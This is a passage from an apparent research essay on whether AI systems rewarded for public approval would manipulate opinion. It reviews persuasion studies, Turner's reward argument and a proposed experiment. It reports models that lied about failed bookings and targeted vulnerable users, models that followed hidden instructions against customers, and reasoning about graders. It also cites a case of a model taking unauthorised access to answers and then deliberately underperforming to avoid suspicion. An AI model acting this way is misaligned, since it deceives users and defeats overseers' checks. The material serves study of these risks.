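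*The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs* (Bossens, Feng and Ong, 2024) simulates an extreme case of such spreading. Artificial agents send one another messages and adopt beliefs by contagion, and every agent can reach every other. AI propagandists typically persuaded half of the simulated humans to adopt an extreme belief, and up to 85% when agents believed only a limited number of channels. Propaganda worked less well when agents drew on more sources, which gives some support to the idea that competing influences keep beliefs stable. The researchers chose the simulation's rules, so these percentages don't carry over to any real population.

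The problem gets worse when there are several AI systems. Suppose five companies supply systems to the region, including a news summariser and a search assistant, and each system lowers residents' standard by 0.02 as a side effect. The standard falls from 0.4 to 0.3. Each company estimates that the standard would have been 0.32 without its own product, so it corrects for 0.02 and treats the other 0.08 of the drop as residents changing their own minds. If the five systems repeat the same message and residents pick it up from whichever they hear first, removing any one system would change nothing, so every company correctly calculates that its own effect is zero. The same problem arises with copies of a single system if designers score each copy only for its own conversations.

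In *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) argue that risks of this kind come from deployment at scale and would remain even if every system followed its users' intentions and values. They worry that people who rely on a few similar models will come to agree because the models share assumptions, rather than because of the evidence. They also see the opposite danger, that each person's assistant will reinforce what that person already believes. They observe that a newspaper's rivals can point out its errors because it prints them publicly, whereas people talk to AI systems in private. Their position paper doesn't measure the size of these effects.

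### How far AI moves political opinion

Since Farquhar and colleagues put forward their hypothesis, researchers have run large experiments on AI persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three, with 76,977 responses in total. UK adults discussed political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them. On average, a conversation moved people's agreement with a policy by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, and those who had initially disagreed by 26.5 points.

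Telling the model to supply facts and evidence persuaded people more than telling it to use storytelling or appeal to their moral values. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average. But the settings that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. When a March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to supply facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions.

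*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders in four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people. The human persuaders included winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and professional canvassers. The best could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table gives the shift in agreement, in points, relative to people who had chatted about something non-political.

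| Human persuaders | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Coaching the debaters against the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but didn't close it. When the researchers slowed the AI by limiting it to messages of about 50 words, sent after a minute and a half, it lost 4.2 points and did no better than the coached debaters. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the slowed version made about 12. Participants couldn't reliably tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both kinds persuaded them about equally.

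An earlier review, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025), pooled previous studies and found too little evidence to conclude that language models and humans differ overall in persuasiveness. Results varied a great deal, perhaps depending on the subject and on how interactive the exchange was. The 2026 experiments are the better guide to what a current system can do in a chat window because they used newer models in live conversation against strong opponents.

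The council's system writes public announcements as well as holding conversations, and written messages also persuade people. In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) found in three experiments with 4,829 people that reading AI-written messages shifted attitudes on several policies, including a carbon tax. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message.

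In all of these experiments, the researchers told the AI to persuade. The results therefore show how far someone can deliberately shift political opinion, whereas stability concerns what happens when nobody is trying to shift it. Opinions that move easily under deliberate persuasion can still be stable without it. A 13-point shift in these experiments is not an estimate of the side effect of a system that answers questions about clinics.

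They still weaken the case for stability in two ways. First, the number of claims predicted persuasion well, and a system can produce many claims just by being thorough, without intending to change anyone's mind. Second, the hypothesis relied on many different influences keeping one another in check. If an AI out-argues trained debaters and canvassers at any hour, the people who are supposed to push back will find it harder to do so.

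### The case that opinion is hard to move

Most of the opinion change in these experiments wore off. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again in September 2026, after five to ten months. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month.

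The drifting standard looks much less alarming if influence fades like this. Suppose each month's fall of 0.02 shrinks to 40% of its original size after one month and to 14% after two, then stays there. After ten months, the latest fall contributes 0.02, the one before it 0.008, and the eight older ones 0.0028 each. The standard has dropped by about 0.05 instead of 0.2, and acceptance has risen to 0.55. At that rate, a drop of 0.2 would take about five years. This estimate could be too high or too low. The fading rates come from separate studies of single conversations, and the calculation is based on the assumptions that what is left after a year never fades further and that each month's effect adds to the last. Hackenburg and colleagues leave for future research whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect.

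An AI that tries to move public opinion also has to get people's attention. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) distinguish receiving a message from accepting it. In two survey experiments with more than 10,000 people, their chatbots persuaded about as well as videos of human advocates, including real campaign advertisements. Support for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower in-state college fees immediately rose by about 13 points and was still up by about 5 points five weeks later. But when the researchers tried to recruit people outside a survey, with an advertisement on Meta's platforms offering $1 for a chat, 73 of the 8,253 people who saw it (0.9%) wrote two or more messages.

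Persuasive effects also shrink outside the survey. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's effect in their experiment would remain in a real advertisement. The median answer was 14%, and the answers ranged from 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues estimate that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter and advertising $100, but this comparison is fragile because it uses the lowest answer, 1%, for the videos and assumes that chatbots lose none of their effect outside the survey. With the median answer, advertising would cost about $7 per persuaded voter, far less than chatbots.

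People may also resist a source they distrust. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT tried to correct misconceptions about economics and persuaded people less when they saw it as politically biased. Residents who see the system as the council's mouthpiece might discount what it tells them. Knowing that the author is an AI doesn't seem to have this effect. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, AI-written messages moved people's views by 9.74 points on average, and the labels made no significant difference, even though nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it.

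These are good reasons to doubt that a political campaign could remake public opinion with chatbots, but they apply less well to the council's system. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the effect of digital content depends on how many people it reaches as well as on how much it moves each of them. Campaigns have to buy that reach. The council's system already has it, because residents must use it to see a doctor or claim a benefit, and they come back month after month. The experiments do not settle what happens when each visit has a tiny effect and the next visit renews it before it fades.

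### Holding out districts, separate surveys and shorter messages

One remedy would be to keep the system's announcements out of some districts. Clerks there would write plain notices, while the system would still schedule appointments and repairs as it does elsewhere. Any difference in residents' standard between these districts and the rest would then come from how the system communicates. The other companies' products would have to stay out of the same districts, or the comparison would miss their combined effect.

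Such a comparison needs many districts. If average standards differ between districts by about 0.05 for unrelated reasons, then with 20 districts in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of 0.03. A drop of 0.05 would probably show up, but if half of it spread to the held-out districts through friends and relatives, the remaining gap of 0.025 would be hard to tell from chance. It would help to choose districts that have little contact with one another and to leave out the ones in between.

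A polling office with its own sample and servers can stop the system from altering the figures, but even an accurate survey doesn't reveal whether people's standards have drifted. The office should therefore keep the answers from before the system started work and survey the same people each year. It should also check whether they pay the levy, because their behaviour may change even if their answers don't. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations raised the share of people signing petitions by 19.7 percentage points, and that effects on attitudes and on behaviour were uncorrelated.

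Limits on the system's public communication would address its influence directly. The council could let it answer practical questions and leave any account of the council's performance to auditors or journalists. It could also cap the length and speed of messages, the only restriction in these experiments that made the AI no more persuasive than skilled human debaters. But those debaters still moved people's opinions by nearly 10 points, and participants said they learned less from the slowed AI. A resident who wants to know why her claim failed may need a long answer. Practical questions are also hard to separate from questions about the council's performance, since "Why have I waited six weeks?" is both.

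Buying systems from several suppliers might restore some of the competition the hypothesis depends on, but it would help little if the suppliers' models had all learned the same habits.

### What would show that stability holds

None of the experiments described so far tests stability directly. A direct test would run the repaired system as the council intends to, with no instruction to persuade anybody, and compare districts that have it with districts that don't. It would probably have to last years for small effects to build up.

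In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) report repeated experiments suggesting that the effect of a short article or video can last up to a week. They also conclude that detecting how several doses of partisan media accumulate would take an unrealistic number of respondents. A government that already polls its population could afford more respondents than a university team, but even it might be unable to detect an effect of the size that matters here.

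Finding no difference isn't enough, because a small study can easily miss a real one. The designers would have to say beforehand how large a change they could tolerate, and then show that the true change is very likely smaller. If they could accept a shift of 0.03 in the standard, they would need roughly 50 districts in each group to estimate the difference to within 0.02 either way. The system could also send twice as many announcements in some districts. If the standard moved further there, that would be a warning even if the change under normal use was too small to detect. Switching the announcements off at the end would show whether residents went back to their old standard.

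Farquhar and colleagues define stability in terms of harm, so the designers would also have to say which changes are harmful. If the standard rose because residents had learned to read the water reports, the change would presumably not be harmful, though the council might disagree.

Even a clean result would apply only to the model the council tested and the other news sources residents had at the time. The council would have to repeat the test if it installed a more fluent system or if the newspaper closed.

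## Whether trained AI systems act on such incentives

The survey reward gives the council's system an incentive to change residents' minds, because concealing failures brings a higher reward than reform does. Carroll and colleagues give several reasons why a trained system may still not do what its reward favours. It may have too little data, training or capability. Its training may also settle on a policy that no small change improves, even though a very different policy would get a higher reward. For example, a system that has learned to mend pipes might never discover that a misleading notice would be rewarded more.

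### Turner's argument about reward

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner raised a more basic doubt in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He thinks reinforcement learning probably won't produce a reward optimizer, which he defines as a system that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Many people, by contrast, expect a very capable system trained this way to end up pursuing reward for its own sake.

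In his example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. Each press strengthens the computations that led up to it, such as recognising trash and picking it up. Suppose the AI later works out what the button does. It has no habit of seeking the button, because no press ever strengthened one. If it now cares about clearing up trash, it also has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would train the AI to press the button instead of clearing up trash.

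Turner disputes the common argument that training must produce systems that aim at reward because it selects for high reward. He argues that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that reliably goes along with it, and that evolution selected for passing on genes without producing animals that aim at passing on genes. He also rejects the argument from mathematical proofs that reinforcement learning finds the best policy, because those proofs apply to agents that explore every option, and an AI that tried everything once would soon destroy itself.

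Turner limits his claim to methods that adjust a policy directly, without a model of the world. He accepts that a system may pursue reward as a weaker, secondary goal, and that he has not analysed training that starts from a language model. That exception now matters because developers routinely apply reinforcement learning to language models, whose earlier training text includes discussion of rewards. Turner has since said that he considers reward optimizers more likely than he did in 2022, partly for this reason, though he still predicts that ordinary training won't produce one spontaneously.

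Turner's argument is mostly a reason to doubt that the council's system would alter the survey. If the polling office's server was out of reach throughout training, tampering with it never brought a reward, and the system would have no particular tendency to try. But training would reinforce concealment, because the system writes bulletins throughout. In some months it happens to leave out the waiting times, more residents accept the council, and the reward goes up, so training makes such bulletins more likely. This doesn't require the system to want a high score or even know that there is a survey. By Turner's reasoning, selecting for a high survey result also selects for whatever goes along with one, which here includes residents not knowing about the failures.

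Carroll and colleagues describe the same process in recommender systems. Even if nobody designed it to, a recommender rewarded for engagement could learn to draw users into a long video series that they finish only because they have already watched hours of it. Language models can also pick up manipulative habits from the human writing they imitate, even when those habits are not rewarded.

### Training on simulated approval

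Whether training finds such behaviour in practice is something researchers can test. Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training. Other language models played its users and gave its answers a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down. After each round of conversations, the researchers trained the model to make approved answers more likely and disapproved ones less likely, and then began another round. They used four settings:

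- **Therapy.** A user describes a strong urge to do something harmful, such as taking drugs, and approves of answers that support it.
- **Booking.** A user asks for a ticket, but the booking tool returns an error that only the model can see.
- **Advice.** A user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and may rate the model better if the experience turns out to be pleasant.
- **Politics.** A user asks a question that reveals a political opinion.

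Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. The model encouraged drug use, told users that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the drawbacks of smoking, and agreed with users' political views, however extreme.

In these runs, every simulated user could be won over by harmful answers. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only some users could, and gave those users background descriptions suggesting that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the model learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful urges, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

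The behaviour would be hard to find if only 2% of users were vulnerable. An auditor who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 13% chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13). Standard tests for flattery and toxic language didn't reveal it either, because the model trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, but it did make the model look safer on the standard tests. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about bookings and learned to talk users out of making them, a subtler way to avoid admitting the error. Similarly,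 if the council's designers screened out every bulletin that hid a failure, the system could still persuade people to expect less, which earns more reward in the example and doesn't require a false statement.

The researchers also let a trained model write out its reasoning where the user couldn't see it. It almost always justified harmful answers as good for the user, sometimes by misreading what she had said, and often expressed a willingness to deceive her for her own benefit. It rarely gave an openly harmful motive. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answer, but if it does, this result fits Turner's account well, because the model had learned to manipulate people apparently without aiming at approval.

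The experiments used simulated users and conversations of one or two exchanges. When the researchers tried conversations of up to ten exchanges, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much further. The result therefore doesn't support the prediction that influence gets worse as systems plan further ahead, although the researchers expect better training methods to change this.

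### Training on votes

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models on a reward closer to the council's. They gave a model the biography of a real candidate for the US Congress and asked for a short campaign speech that was as compelling as possible but faithful to the biography. GPT-4o-mini then simulated 20 voters with different life stories, who each read two speeches and chose a candidate.

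The researchers trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 1,024 candidates and tested them on another 1,024. In *rejection fine-tuning*, the model trains only on whichever of two speeches most voters preferred. In *text feedback*, the researchers' own method, the model also learns to predict what the voters thought of both speeches.

The paper's summary reports that a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but these figures come from different models. After training with text feedback, Llama's vote share against its own untrained version was 4.9 percentage points above an even split. The other two figures are for Qwen after rejection fine-tuning, and they are relative increases over the untrained Qwen's rates.

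| Model and training | Votes won against its untrained version | Speeches with disinformation, before and after | Speeches with populist language, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 52.4% | 5.7% → 7.0% | 26.7% → 30.0% |
| Qwen, text feedback | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% | 26.7% → 29.9% |
| Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 54.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 24.5% |
| Llama, text feedback | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% | 23.0% → 25.0% |

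A 22.3% rise in disinformation therefore means about 13 more speeches containing it in every thousand. But disinformation rose in all four versions, even though they had instructions to stay faithful to the facts.

The definition of disinformation is also narrow. GPT-4o checked whether a speech contained any number or statistic that was not in the material the model had received. A true figure that the model remembered from elsewhere would count as disinformation, but a false claim without numbers would not, and neither would leaving out a scandal. This check would miss most of the ways the council's system could conceal failures.

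The disinformation result also depends on how the simulated voters are described. When El and Zou described them only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city, disinformation didn't change on average, while populist language rose by 19.3%. They tested human participants only on sales pitches, and the participants preferred the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%). That was close to the gain with simulated customers, but it doesn't show that real voters would respond the same way.

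El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o-mini on the election task, but OpenAI's service rejected the job because of its political content. A council that used a commercial service might also be rejected, but it could train an open model on its own computers, as El and Zou did.

The council's best option is to fix the problem, which the models in these experiments can't do. A speechwriting model can't improve a candidate's record, and in the booking setting the tool fails whatever the model does. The experiments show that rewarding approval can favour misleading words over honest ones, but not what a model would do if it could also fix the problem.

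### Instructions and user ratings

A system can also behave this way without special training if its operator asks for a result. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as customer-service assistants. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended when it had no instructions to favour either, such as a $420 refund over a $150 travel voucher. They then instructed the model, without the customer's knowledge, to get the customer to take the other option. They paired each message from a customer in difficulty with a copy that reversed one sentence, changing "Money is extremely tight for me right now" to "Money is not an issue for me right now," for example.

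Fourteen of the models followed the hidden instruction, and twelve used customers' distress or money worries as a reason to comply. The nine open models pushed the chosen option in 54% of replies, compared with 14% without the instruction. The instruction raised the share of replies that exploited the customer's situation by 10 percentage points more for customers who mentioned money worries than for the matching customers. GPT-6.1-sol was the exception and pushed the option in at most 2.1% of replies. Jiang and colleagues did not test the effect of training on customers' choices, so their result applies to the press officer who asks the council's system to build trust, but not directly to the survey reward.

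Evidence from a widely used product is harder to interpret. In spring 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. The forum post *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* attributes the flattery to training on ratings from ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. If that is right, real users' approval produced the behaviour that Williams and colleagues found with simulated users. However, the post is a critic's account, written in an afternoon, and it doesn't separate the effect of the ratings from the effects of the update's other changes.

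### Models that reason about their graders

Developers have better evidence on whether models pay attention to how they are scored. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, a post that OpenAI also published, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied metagaming, their term for reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen instead of about the task itself. They report that it became more common during some of the training that improved the abilities of o3 and newer OpenAI models. A reply on another forum, *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, questions whether their examples show metagaming. It also quotes their caveats that metagaming is not harmful in itself and that successful cheating stayed very rare.

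*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined how models behave, as well as what they write about grading. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested how much a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They made two copies of a model and trained each further on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other set swapped these preferences.

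In one test, the model could finish a programming task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A copy of o3 saved late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned from documents that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a copy saved earlier, the figures were 40% and 24%. Before seeing any of the documents, the late copy broke the promise at a rate close to 87%, so the main effect was that it became more honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. These copies had no safety training, and the results don't describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

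This is some evidence against Turner. When the documents said that the grader rewarded honesty, the late copy usually gave up finishing the task, as a reward optimizer in his sense would. But a model may keep a promise for other reasons, and Højmark and colleagues suspect that both sets of documents made the model more honest by drawing attention to honesty. They also count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, whereas Turner's doubt is about systems that value reward for its own sake. Even so, the gap between 87% and 9% weakens the assumption that a trained model's behaviour depends little on its beliefs about reward.

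If the council's system had only learned a habit of writing reassuring bulletins, it would probably go on writing them after the council changed the reward. If its behaviour depended on its beliefs about scoring, it might look for ways to raise the survey figure that it had never tried in training, and it might hide them. Højmark and colleagues cite a report by the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude Mythos gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then handed in a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A polling office that looked only for implausibly high figures would not catch a system that did this.

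### The untested case

No published experiment appears to have rewarded a model for an authority's perceived legitimacy. *Do You Trust the Process?* (Balepur, Pei and Sundaram, 2025) is probably the closest. It simulates a humanitarian organisation that distributes goods such as solar panels among 15 households over 25 rounds. An agent trained by reinforcement learning decides the quality of service each household gets. Households that trust the organisation less are more likely to refuse its services, and their trust depends on the quality of service they have received and on how fairly the organisation treats their neighbours.

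The agent is rewarded for how many households it serves, how well it serves them and how much of its budget it saves, but not for trust. When the reward gave heavy weight to saving, the agent scored well by providing almost nothing, and trust fell. When it gave equal weight to saving and serving, agents that knew each household's initial trust scored better in communities with low or moderate trust, but fairness and trust didn't improve. Balepur and colleagues suspect that these agents stopped serving households that were likely to refuse. The agent also can't talk to anybody, so it can raise trust only by serving people better or more fairly, whereas the council's problem arises when a system can also talk to people.

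### An experiment on acceptance

An experiment to test the argument would need a simulated region where a language model manages public services and writes announcements. Each month, the model would divide a fixed number of staff hours among clinics, repairs and benefit claims, then write a bulletin and answer residents' questions. A separate program would keep an accurate record of services. Other language models would play the residents, who would have their own standards and learn about the council from their own experience, their neighbours and the bulletins. At the end of each month, the residents would answer a poll on whether the council has the right to govern.

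The researchers would train copies of the same model on different rewards:

| Reward | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Share of residents who say the council has the right to govern | The case under test |
| Share of residents who are satisfied with services | Shows whether legitimacy behaves differently from ordinary approval |
| Quality of services in the true record | Shows what the model does when residents' beliefs don't count |
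| Quality of services against residents' starting standard | Tests the frozen-belief repair |
| The score from another, randomly chosen run | Shows which changes come from further training alone |

Every copy would get the same instruction to inform residents accurately, because El and Zou found that such an instruction did not ensure accuracy. An untrained copy would serve as the baseline.

The region should come in several versions, including one where extra staff hours would improve services a great deal and one where they would improve them only slightly. The formula for acceptance predicts that a model rewarded for acceptance will choose reform in the first and other methods in the second. The researchers could also vary whether residents discover hidden failures after a few months, since discovery should make concealment less attractive to a system that plans ahead. Williams and colleagues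 had trouble with longer training, so runs of one or two months would be a sensible start.

In a further version, residents would never see the bulletins. A misleading bulletin then couldn't raise acceptance, so training wouldn't encourage one. Suppose the model rewarded for acceptance leaves a known failure out of 40% of its bulletins when residents read them and 15% when they don't, while the model rewarded for actual services does so in 12% and 10%. The difference is 25 percentage points for the first model and 2 for the second, so about 23 points would be due to rewarding acceptance where bulletins can influence it. Jiang and colleagues use the same kind of comparison to isolate the effect of an instruction.

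The measures would have to distinguish the four ways of raising the score. The true record would show how much services improved. Researchers could detect concealment by asking residents how long they think the clinic queues are and comparing their answers with the record. Asking how long a wait residents would accept from any government would show whether their standard had fallen. Researchers could also give the model access to a copy of the poll file and log any attempt to change it. They could compare each bulletin with the record and count omitted failures as well as invented figures. They should report the results separately for residents who are easily reassured, or they might miss the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

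Researchers could use Højmark and colleagues' method to find out why the trained model behaves as it does. They would train one copy on invented documents stating that the polling office scores it on acceptance, and another on documents stating that auditors score it on accuracy. If the first copy wrote misleading bulletins and the second wrote honest ones, the model's behaviour would depend on its beliefs about scoring. If both wrote the same bulletins, a habit would be the more likely explanation, as Turner's argument suggests.

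Training produces somewhat different models each time, so the researchers would have to repeat every condition several times and compare whole runs, not thousands of bulletins from a single run. If they found no manipulation, the reason might be that the model never produced a misleading bulletin, so training had nothing to strengthen. They could check this by putting a few such bulletins into the early rounds of some runs. If the model kept using them, the incentive was strong enough to sustain the behaviour once it had appeared. If the model dropped them and went on repairing clinics, even where the formula favours concealment, that would be good evidence against the argument.

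Simulated residents can't show how real people would judge a government, so a last stage would need human participants. Researchers could tell them about a fictional council, show them bulletins from differently trained models, and then ask about its conduct, what they expect of a government, and whether the council has the right to govern. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India that measure how often a model uses manipulative techniques separately from how much it changes people's beliefs and behaviour. The council study should also measure these separately, because a misleading bulletin can fail to persuade anybody and an accurate one can make people much more accepting of the council. Afterwards, the researchers should show participants the true record and ask them the same questions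 again.
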